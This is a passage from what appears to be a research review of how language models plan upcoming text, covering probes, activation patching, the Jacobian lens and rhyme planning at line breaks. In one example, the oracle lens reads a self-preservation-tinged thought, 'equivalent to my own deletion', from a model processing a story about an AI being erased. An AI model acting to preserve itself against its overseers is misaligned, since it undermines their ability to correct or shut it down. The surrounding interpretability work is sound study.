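Some of the jump would occur even without a plan, because the break is the first position where the next token belongs to the second paragraph. Another experiment helps show how much of the information goes beyond that token. The researchers had the model write about cleaning a house and then about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. For every K, they built hybrid activations for the break, with layers 1 to K from one run and the rest from the other, and checked which topic the continuation resembled.

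The hybrid fixes the vector at the break in every layer, so the topic can reach the new paragraph only if later positions read it through attention or the last layer determines the first word. The first 25 of the 42 layers changed the similarity by less than 0.05, layers 25 to 35 by 0.15 to 0.25, and the last layer by about 0.1. The model therefore got more of the topic through attention to layers 25 to 35 than through the first word. This test used one pair of topics and scored the best match among 64 samples, so the exact layers may not generalize.

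If the topic doesn't appear at the break until around layer 30, later positions have about a dozen layers left to use it. That is probably enough to influence word choice, but not to work out a paragraph's structure from scratch.

To find out whether the break itself causes the plan to form, Pochinkov and colleagues replaced tokens up to ten positions before or after the real break with a paragraph break and ran the continuation decoder there. With a paragraph break inserted five tokens before the real one, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. It was 0.62 at the real break and 0.31 with a break inserted five tokens after it.

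When a paragraph break is inserted too early, the model appears to treat the first paragraph as finished and immediately bring up the second topic. This fits the look-back account well. Because both topics are named in the prompt, attention at the inserted break could retrieve the second one there, without any preparation at earlier tokens.

But the results are noisy and varied a lot from token to token. The real break scored 0.62 in this experiment and 0.48 in the main one, although the two should nearly agree. Pochinkov and colleagues say a break can cause a plan to form in certain cases but not generally. The blog post says the break has some significance but "is not uniquely significant".

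### What a continuation can hide

The low score before the break is weaker evidence than it appears. This follows from the method's design, though *ParaScopes* does not test it. A continuation decoder shows what the model would write next if it had only the activations at one position. In the middle of a paragraph about blockchain, that is the rest of a sentence about blockchain. The activations may also contain weaker information about Mayan architecture, but the stronger information about the current sentence may keep it out of the output.

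Suppose the activations at "pear" in the packing list "a pear, a hammer" strongly represent fruit and faintly represent hand tools. If a researcher copied them into an empty prompt, the model might write a comma and then "an apple". Comparing this with "a hammer", the researcher would find no sign of the second item, even though the model was already working on it in the original list. This method would miss the case that matters most for parallel processing, in which a position serves two goals at once and the current one dominates.

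The method also examines one position at a time. If the model does a small part of the work at each of ten tokens before the break, each token may hold too little to change the topic of a continuation. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that planning information may be spread over many tokens. The empty prompt makes this worse because it doesn't contain the request for a second paragraph, so a partial result such as "the other topic comes next" has nothing to refer to.

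A decoder trained on the second topic could detect a weak signal even if the first topic dominated. The autoencoder decoder would be a natural choice, but the researchers ran their token-by-token test only with the continuation decoder. The regressions that Yan, Zhu and Sanborn trained on number lists found such a signal at ordinary tokens. The sharp rise at the paragraph break is therefore good evidence that the next topic becomes dominant there, but the model may have started working on it earlier.

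### Attributes of a whole answer

The end of a prompt is also a boundary, followed by an entire answer. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six attributes of the complete answer from the activations that produce its first token. Two concern the answer's structure (length in tokens and number of reasoning steps) and two its content (which animal appears in a story, and which option the model picks after explaining its reasoning). The other two are whether the answer is correct and whether the model's verdict on a factual statement is correct.

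The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The researchers trained them on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. For length and reasoning steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the real values in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. For the other four attributes, the probes beat chance in both versions. In each of four model families, with sizes up to 72 billion parameters, the probes did better on larger models.

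Probes can pick up quirks of one dataset, so Dong and colleagues also trained them on one set of prompts and tested them on another, such as a different collection of maths problems. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. The tuned models were much worse than the probes at predicting how long their own answers would be.

The researchers then applied two of the probes at evenly spaced points along the answer. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and rose again near the end. The researchers suggest that the model starts with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context for the attribute to become clear. If this is right, information about later content is weakest in the middle of an item.

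There is a simpler explanation for the dip. The researchers trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt. If a model stores the same information in a different form in the middle of a sentence, these probes will fail to read it. Training a new probe at each point would show which explanation is correct.

Another difficulty is that the prompt reveals a lot about the answer. A hard maths problem needs more steps than an easy one, and a story that begins in a park is more likely to feature a squirrel than a shark. The models also wrote without randomness, so, as with the number lists, a probe could succeed by reading a good summary of the text so far. Neither beating chance nor succeeding on similar prompts from another dataset rules this out.

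### Whether the model uses what a decoder finds

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to calling such results planning. Their example is a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model can produce them without a plan by adding two at every step. They therefore argue that evidence of planning has to be causal, and propose a stricter definition in which a planned word must also influence the words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can find, from "causally active planning sites", which only patching can establish.

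Hanna and Ameisen then tested one of Dong and colleagues' results. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. As in the original study, a probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict the animal. With four possible animals, the probe's F1 score on Llama-3-8B was 0.6 to 0.7 (F1 measures accuracy by balancing false alarms against misses). Two Qwen models came close, and the other Qwen models stayed below 0.5.

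Next, they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They replaced the activations in all layers at the first prompt's last token with those from the second prompt. If the choice of animal was stored there, the model should write the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. Llama-3-8B, the only model that both studies used, switched to the second animal more often than the others.

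They also point out that nothing in the sentences led up to the animal. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage. Many other animals could be small and curious, so the model could easily have picked the fox at the last moment.

This is strong evidence that the last token of the prompt alone does not determine the animal, but weaker evidence that the model had made no choice. The patch left the rest of the first prompt in place, including the opening sentence of the story, so the model could use that text again or use a choice stored at several positions. Hanna and Ameisen note that if several features contribute to the choice, an intervention would have to reach all of them. Dong and colleagues say it remains to be investigated whether and how the representations influence the answer.

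The objection applies less directly to the continuation decoder than to a probe. When Pochinkov and colleagues copy the activations at a break into an empty prompt, the model writes about the next topic, so it can use the information. But the empty prompt contains no other information about that topic. In the original text, the model could also attend to the request, and it might have written the same paragraph even if the break had contained nothing about it. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the original text and change only the break, as Hanna and Ameisen did with the end of the prompt. *ParaScopes* leaves open how much the decoded information affects the model's output in the original text.

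In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether later text could be predicted from the earlier text alone by giving a separate predictor the same text without the activations. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Every story started from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so differences in the prompt could not provide clues about the later text. The models also chose their words with some randomness, so a summary of the opening did not determine the rest.

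OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol marked 23,355 main events in the stories and gave each one or more labels for what it changed: a character's mind, a relationship between characters, or the outside world. In a sample of 30 stories, at least two of three human readers accepted 92% of the events. The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of events that had not yet begun. The gap between events averaged 344 characters, or several lines of text, so predicting the labels would require information about much more than the next few tokens.

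In all four models, the probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how often each type occurs overall. But a reader could also guess from the text that a quarrel will probably lead to some change in a relationship. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of classifier on a separate Google model's embeddings of the text up to that point. For the next event, the probes on the activations did better than both of the main text-based predictors in every model, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. From the second event onwards, they had no significant advantage over both.

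This partly answers the objection. At the end of an event, some information about the next event is easier to read from the activations than from a good summary of the text. The apparent foresight over four or more events may only reflect the regularity of stories. However, the comparison depends on the embedding model. A better text predictor might close the gap for the next event too, and the researchers say their result doesn't show that the text lacks the information.

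They also tried to steer the stories. From the end of the prompt onwards, they pushed the activations at every token in the direction that the probe associated with a change in relationships, or in the opposite direction. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the two strongest settings raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, but made the writing somewhat worse. The steering could have this effect by acting on each token separately, without changing any plan stored at the end of an event. In Gemma-4-31B, where the probes had worked best, a smaller trial of the same method gave no comparable control over the story.

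## What fills the activations when a list changes category

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method produces ranked lists of words, which can show a second topic below the dominant one. A continuation decoder would hide that second topic. Among other things, they used the J-lens to follow what a model's activations contain as it reads a list that changes category.

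### From an activation to a list of words

A small change to the vector at one position in a middle layer can change which words the model is likely to write, there or later. This vector, x(i, l), is the residual stream at position i as it enters layer l. A change to it passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at position i and at every later position j. If the change is small enough, its effect is linear, and the Jacobian, a table of derivatives, describes it. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector.

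A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the general tendency of an activation to lead to a word and the particular use the model makes of it in that text. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J(l) = average over texts and over all i ≤ j of ∂x(j, final) / ∂x(i, l)

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's own output step:

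scores = softmax( W · norm( J(l) · x(i, l) ) )

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the model's output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is the set of tokens with the highest scores. The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used on filler dots, is the same procedure without J(l).

In the packing list "a pear, a hammer", the activation at "pear" might contain a weak component that tends to make models write "hammer" sooner or later. The J-lens could then list "hammer" below the fruit words, but it would not show when the word is due, because it averages over the next token and all later ones. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest Jacobians are those where i = j and those at a few specific positions. It therefore treats the lens as a mixture of two readouts, one of imminent tokens and one of concepts that matter over longer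 distances, and proposes masking the i = j terms to separate them.

The lens also gives each token a direction in every layer, called its J-lens vector, which researchers can use to change the model's activations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the soccer component with an equally strong rugby component, and the model answered "Rugby". They changed a planned rhyme in the same way, as a later section describes. They use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that can be reproduced by a positively weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. This component accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

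### The layers where the words are abstract

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them from 0 to 100 by depth. The readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they show concepts that often appear in neither the input nor the next token. In the last few layers, they show the token the model is about to write. If the same proportions held in the 40-layer model used for the packing list, the abstract words would appear between layers 15 and 37, leaving enough layers for a relay between positions.

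Several measurements support these limits. The top words rarely match the model's next token in the early layers, match it slightly more often in the middle layers, and much more often in the final layers. The top word also tends to stay the same from one position to the next in the middle layers, but not in the early or final layers.

All of these measurements use the lens, so the early noise might come from the lens itself. To check, the researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They varied the blend and, without using the lens, measured how close the resulting activation was to each country's. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From around layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other, so the activations themselves do seem to change at that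 depth.

Even so, the early layers may contain more than the J-lens shows. According to *U-Space* (2026), a modified version, the R-lens, reads them more cleanly. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they set the upper limit partly after the fact, and that next-token predictions sometimes appear within the middle band.

### What a readout leaves out

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only show concepts that have a single-token name. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". Barez and colleagues point out that if only "photo" is visible, a reader cannot tell which longer word it belongs to. A readout is also an unordered set of words, so if "pear" and "hammer" both appear, nothing marks one as the current item and the other as the next. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top words.

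The J-lens can also miss information that matters particularly at transitions, such as what a model uses to decide when to end a line. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with a fixed line width, which requires some record of how many characters the line already has. No numbers appeared in the readout, and when the researchers swapped the J-lens components for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the model still broke the line in the same place. When they asked for the line's length instead, numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer.

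The lens may also favour content that lasts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites a result by Ostrow and colleagues that the lens tends to find directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions. If so, a brief hand-over from one token to the next would be easy to miss.

The basic method works outside Anthropic. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested it on 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens vector halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. Like any steering result, this does not show that the models use the vectors when nobody intervenes.

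*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three outside assessments published by Anthropic. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with two colleagues. It did not include the list experiments, so those rest on Anthropic's own results. In the replication, the lens recovered hidden intermediate words in translation and in text with typos, and swapping components weakly affected which item the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact, so that test gave no clear evidence of an intermediate step.

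The result of a readout can also depend on the word list used to interpret it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used readouts to predict whether a model would write a certain marker. With Anthropic's word list, the median score across four benchmarks was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A longer list raised it to 0.72.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a broader objection in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, that the whole analysis rests on what a model could report. He is criticising the comparison with consciousness, but his objection also applies to planning, because the lens would miss a plan that does not push the model towards particular words. axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* relays another of his objections, that the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure. Gurnee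 and colleagues agree that it does, though less reliably and mainly in later layers.

### Lists of 80 words

To find out how much the J-space can hold, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 comma-separated lists of 80 words and applied the lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 in at least one layer of the middle band.

In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words already read were present in the activations at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list went on, because older words dropped out. Only one or two were present in a single layer.

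When the list came from one category, by contrast, nearly all 80 words appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words that the model had not yet read. After only the word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category through the words that belong to it, rather than recalling dozens of entries separately.

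The counting method supports this reading. A single layer has only 25 places, so it cannot contain 80 words by this measure. The 14 sampled layers in the middle band have 350 places in total, and a general representation of animals could easily fill many of them with animal names. Next-token prediction may also contribute, because the word after a comma in a list of animals is probably another animal. Unread animals would therefore rank high even if the model were only preparing to predict the next item.

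Estimates of capacity therefore depend on what counts as one thing. In another test, the researchers rebuilt activations from J-lens vectors and stopped when adding another vector helped no more than adding a random direction. This typically took about 25 vectors, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes as "a few dozen concepts". The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider that number too high, since several words can describe aspects of one object or scene. They prefer to speak of a small number of coherent ideas. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues warn that the count leaves out concepts without a single-token name, which would make it too low.

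When a model moves from one list item to another, whether the words are related matters more than the total number of words. The activations might easily hold a second fruit alongside a pear because both belong to the same general category, but a hammer would have to compete with the pear for space or share it as one of a few unrelated words.

### Animals followed by colours

Gurnee and colleagues then changed the category partway through a list. One list had eight animals followed by eight colours. After the first colour, colour words already dominated the readout and most of the animals had disappeared from it. They also built lists of four 20-word blocks, with a different category in each block. Each category appeared in the readout at the start of its block, stayed throughout and disappeared within a few words after the next block began.

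Within a block, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the arrival of a new category removes them, rather than age alone. This may also explain why unrelated words disappear so quickly, since a list of them changes category at almost every comma.

When a list changes category, the new topic replaces the old one after a short overlap, but it is less clear how the two share the activations during that overlap. A word counts as present if it ranks high in any middle layer, so the old category might remain in some layers while the new one appears in others. The single-layer analysis covered lists of one category and lists of unrelated words, but not lists with several blocks. The overlap is therefore not yet evidence that one vector in one layer represents both topics.

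When a category disappears from the readout, the model may still be able to use it, because the activations at earlier commas remain in the cache and attention can retrieve them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this lets the J-space change more abruptly than human working memory, because a model doesn't have to keep information active if it can look it up. This fits the look-back account well, since a model could drop the old item at once and still refer to it ten tokens later.

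In another experiment, researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that copy J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully, then checked how many of the top 25 words at each position survived in ordinary documents. In the layers with the largest effect, 67% survived, compared with 86% after they switched off the same number of random heads. The model's preferred next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. Unlike the list counts, this is an intervention, and it shows that attention helps carry the content of the J-space from token to token, which helps explain how content persists between category changes. The experiment did not test what happens at a category change.

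A more basic limitation of the list experiments is that Sonnet 4.5 was reading the lists, not writing them. Nothing up to the last animal indicated that colours came next, so the model could not have prepared for them. The results therefore show what persists after a transition but give little evidence about planning before one. In the paragraph experiments by Pochinkov and colleagues, by contrast, the prompt announced both topics. To look for planning with the J-lens, researchers could tell a model which categories to list, then search the readouts for the second category while the model is still writing the first.

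### Parts of the answer during the question

In one set of experiments, the next part of a conversation did appear early in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, the version before training as an assistant. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and says "all my pain is gone". At "is", well before the user's request, the assistant version's readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the base model's contained "pain", "now" and "feels".

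An assessment of danger could be part of understanding the sentence rather than preparation for a reply. A more specific test used seven prompts in which a user asked the model to think of something from a category but not to reveal it yet. In the assistant version, the item the model later named was already at or near the top of the readout while the model processed the request. In the base model, the item usually appeared only once the answer had begun.

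Training may explain this. A base model has to predict every token, including the user's. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that training as an assistant removes this need, so the activations on the user's tokens can be used for the assistant's response. Work on the answer then has less competition from next-token prediction in the gradient, as in the graph prompts of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues.

The evidence is limited, however. The test used only seven prompts, which explicitly ask the model to choose something in advance. The researchers also took the best rank anywhere in the user's message, which makes a match easier to find, and they did not intervene on the early choice in this comparison. The test shows that a model can hold a choice for its answer before its own turn begins, but not that it would make one early in an ordinary conversation.

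### What appears at full stops and line breaks

When Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, its readout contains the introspective words described earlier, along with "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The activations seem to track progress through the task. A signal like this could help a model move from one item to the next, but it may serve only the next token, since the model has to either write another number or stop. The example comes from a single prompt, in a display where researchers select which words to follow, and nobody removed "halfway" or "done" to see whether the counting changed.

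A different method suggests that activations at boundaries differ in kind from those elsewhere. The J-lens cannot produce phrases, so Gurnee and colleagues built an "oracle lens" for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One network learns to turn a phrase into the direction that activations typically have when the model is about to write that phrase. A second network, the oracle, receives an activation and proposes several phrases. During training, it is rewarded when a weighted sum of the phrases' directions comes close to the activation. On average, the weighted sum reproduces 31% of the variation in the activations, after a rescaling that evens out their dimensions.

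At most tokens, the oracle's phrases resemble the text that comes next. Inside a line of code, for example, the oracle completed "for k" with ", v in list(d.items". But at full stops, line breaks and the closing tags of messages, they are often comments on the situation. In a story where an AI system learns that someone plans to erase it, the oracle's phrases at an email's timestamp included "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When Haiku continued the text from the same point, it wrote only "2 hours ago".

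The oracle's training does not treat boundary tokens differently, so Gurnee and colleagues attribute the contrast to the activations. If they are right, boundary tokens contain an assessment of what the model has just read rather than a plan for the next item. An assessment could still prepare for later text, since a model that has detected a threat may respond to it several sentences later. But the researchers give examples of the pattern without counting how often it occurs, and they did not change the boundary activations to test their effect. Their two detailed examples come from a timestamp and the indentation before a line of code, which are boundaries only in a loose sense.

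Nanda and his colleagues found something similar in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole expressions such as "what does this mean". On ambiguous text, these tokens appeared in the J-lens readout more often at punctuation than at ordinary tokens. In Wikipedia articles, they were strongest at paragraph breaks. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," they appeared at the line break, followed by words for "song" or "poem". The model seems to infer the genre there because the line break means the text is probably verse. Predicting the next word also depends on the genre, so breadcrumbs are enough to explain this.

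They also intervened on prompts with puns, wordplay and verse by pushing the activations away from these directions, mostly at punctuation and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Qwen then recognised the puns and wordplay less often and was less likely to continue a poem in rhyme. Nanda calls the results preliminary. The team chose the prompts because the tokens were prominent there, and removing the directions instead of pushing against them had little effect. Steering at any single position also failed, which suggests that the model spreads this work over several tokens even when the readout is strongest at a break.

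## Where a planned rhyme is stored at a line break

The two lines of a rhyming couplet end in words that rhyme. Once a model has read "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a line break, the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with "fright", such as "night". That word is usually about eight tokens away, and many different words could come before it. In this section, "fright" is the rhyme word and "night" is the closing word.

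Couplets are a cleaner test than paragraphs because the boundary is a visible token, the first line sets the rhyme before the second begins, and researchers can use a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the model's second line rhymes. They can also change the rhyme by changing one word of the prompt, which gives them closely matched texts for activation patching.

A model that plans would choose "night", or at least a few candidates, before starting the second line, whereas one that improvises would look back at "fright" only when it reaches the closing word.

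A couplet can only show whether the model prepares the end of the second line at the line break or later. It can't show whether the model works on the second line midway through the first, because there is no rhyme to plan for until the model reaches "fright".

### Two candidate words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first causal evidence that language models plan rhymes came from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

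To find out how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which substitutes for the model's MLPs and has 30 million features. Each feature is inactive on most text and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a word or a sound. Few features are active at once, so the researchers could graph which ones activated which others on the way to the output.

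Important parts of the circuit were at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and features for meaning combining at the last moment to favour "rabbit". Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et", and these activated features for two words that would fit, "rabbit" and "habit". The vector at the line break therefore contained two possible endings before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promoted other features, just before the last word of the second line, that make the model write "rabbit".

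The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line could end in "a powerful habit" instead. They also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a "green" feature from another poem, at each token, one token at a time. This affected the line's last word only when they did it at the line break.

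In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" led the model to end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It did so even when the word didn't rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70% may include close synonyms.

Injection shows that a closing word stored at the break can determine how the line ends. Suppression is better evidence that the model stores a word there by itself, because it removes something that was already active. But Lindsey and colleagues describe suppression in detail for only one couplet. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. Either their transcoder lacks the right features for the other half, or Haiku doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026) also objects in *Planning or Improvisation?*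 that Lindsey and colleagues report no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

### Steering at the end of the first line

Haiku's weights are not public, and training a transcoder for even a modest-sized model takes days on an expensive chip. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs much less computation, which let them test 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

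They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light" or with "tree", and set aside 20 per family for testing. To steer from one family to another, they took the difference between the two families' average activations on the remaining lines and multiplied it by 1.5.

They added this vector in one layer at one token, either the rhyme word or the line break, and had the model write the second line 50 times for each test prompt. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and position that worked best.

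The simplest metric is the share of second lines that end in a word from the target rhyme family. Another metric, regeneration, deletes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model fill in that word again. If the rest of the second line leads up to a rhyme with "light", the model should choose a word from that family more often than chance. The remaining metrics compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. They measure how often the most likely token changes, how often the KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) exceeds 1, and how early in the line each first happens.

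Steering at the rhyme word worked in all 23 models. In all but the weakest rhymers, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models as small as one billion parameters.

That conclusion depends on a broad definition of planning. Maar and colleagues count any earlier activation that encodes properties of a later goal word as a planning representation, and the sound of the rhyme word qualifies. The claim is correct by that definition, but it doesn't mean that a billion-parameter model picks its closing word in advance. Steering at the rhyme word typically works in the lower layers, where the activation still mostly represents the word itself. If the added vector simply makes "tree" look like "light" to later positions, a model that plans nothing and looks back when it needs a rhyme would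 also write "night". Regeneration beat chance in every model, so the rhyme does affect earlier words in the line, but a model could achieve this by attending to the rhyme word at every step.

The line break is a better place to test for a stored plan because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a strong effect only in some middle layers of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and was slightly less effective than steering at the rhyme word.

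One feature in Gemma2 9B, which is active on words that rhyme with "night", suggests what the break contains. In a sample of 100 couplets with this rhyme, the feature was also consistently active at the break after the first line, but not at the break after the second. Both lines end in the same sound, so if the break only summarised the word before it, the feature would be active both times. A rhyme is still due after the first line, but not after the second. In Llama 3.1 8B, where steering at the break had little effect, a similar feature was active on the words but not at the breaks.

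At the line break, these models seem to store a sound more than a specific word. On one prompt, Maar and colleagues tried to steer the closing word towards either of two rhyming words, "light" or "night". By steering at the break, they changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may need a larger model, such as Haiku.

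### Readable at the break, but rarely used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui used probes to find where information about the closing word is readable, then patched the same positions to find where the model uses it. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first lines of 1,200 couplets, and the models being studied completed them. Linear probes at different layers and positions were trained on 1,000 of these couplets to identify the closing word the model wrote, then tested on the other 200.

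As a negative control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text from the Pile, a large mixed collection, to predict the token one or more places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from how common each token is. In the couplets, the closing word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the break predicted it far better than such guessing would. Probes at the break and at the rhyme word also did better than probes at the tokens of the second line.

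This advantage of the break over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to eight billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest models.

The control shows that models don't carry readable information about every token eight places ahead, but it doesn't show that they have chosen the closing word. If "fright" is readable at the break, a probe can learn that couplets with "fright" often close on "night" or "light", and one of the scores allows it five guesses. A stricter control would give a classifier only the rhyme word and measure how often it predicts the right closing word. Ma and Rui acknowledge that attention may gather information about the rhyme at the break without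 any later computation using it.

Ma and Rui's probes help explain the dip that Dong and colleagues found in the middle of answers. Dong and colleagues reused probes from the end of the prompt, but Ma and Rui trained new ones for the later positions and still found the closing word harder to read there. For rhymes, at least, information about the end of a line seems to weaken once the line is under way, or to take a form that no linear probe can read.

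The patching experiments used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". Each experiment patched activations from one prompt into a run on the other and sampled 20 completions per pair. The score is the share of lines that rhymed with the word from the prompt that supplied the activations. Both prompts in a pair also contained the same opening for the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch couldn't work by making the model start the line differently.

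The table shows what this share was for seven of the models when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position in all layers at once.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

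In the seven models not shown, patching the break never changed more than 7% of lines. In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, probes could read information about the closing word at the break, but changing that information had almost no effect on the rhyme. The models took the rhyme from the rhyme word instead. If the newer Qwen 3.6 27B works the same way, this could explain why the poetry test failed when Neel Nanda and his colleagues tried the J-lens on it.

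### How the rhyme moves in Gemma-3-27B

Patching Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers one at a time shows how it differs from other models. Replacing the activation at the rhyme word was highly effective in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching at the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where it changed the rhyme in 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

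In the upper half of the network, the second line's rhyme evidently depends on the line break and hardly at all on the rhyme word. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. The comma before the break, which is a separate token in Gemma, had almost no effect in any layer.

They then looked for the attention heads that move the information. Replacing the output of any single head at the break had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the break to the rhyme word. Three heads, in layers 28 and 30, put at least 95% of their attention on that word. Replacing the outputs of the top three heads had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of lines.

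A head's output may include information from positions other than the rhyme word, so Ma and Rui also isolated the information that heads carry from the rhyme word to the break. They ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's activation replaced and saved each head's output at the break. They then ran the original prompt again, inserting only the saved outputs of the five heads. This switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole vector at the break. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing the outputs of MLPs at the break.

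The 90% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because five heads was the best of several set sizes tested on the same five pairs of prompts. Sets of 10 and 15 heads reached only 47% and 32%. The interval around the 63% is wide mainly because there were only five pairs. In layer 33, the rate ranged from 40% for one pair to 90% for another, and 20 samples from the same prompt can't make up for having so few prompts. Ma and Rui say a larger set of prompt pairs would show whether the heads involved depend on the rhyme.

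The evidence for a difference between models is stronger. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors, using ten rhyme families and 20 held-out prompts for each pair of families they tested. Steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break, at layers between 30 and 40, produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines, but steering had little effect on the two other large models. Maar and colleagues had independently found the same difference between Gemma-3-27B and the Qwen and Llama models.

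Another experiment by Maar and colleagues shows that the model can still use the rhyme word after the "handoff". They prevented later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the line break, the rhyme word, or both. With both blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well. With only one blocked, it still could, although its second lines led up to the rhyme most reliably when it had access to both. The break is therefore enough to redirect the rhyme in most cases, but the model doesn't need it. Heimersheim and Nanda draw this distinction between the two directions of patching. If the break is unavailable, the model can apparently look up the rhyme word instead.

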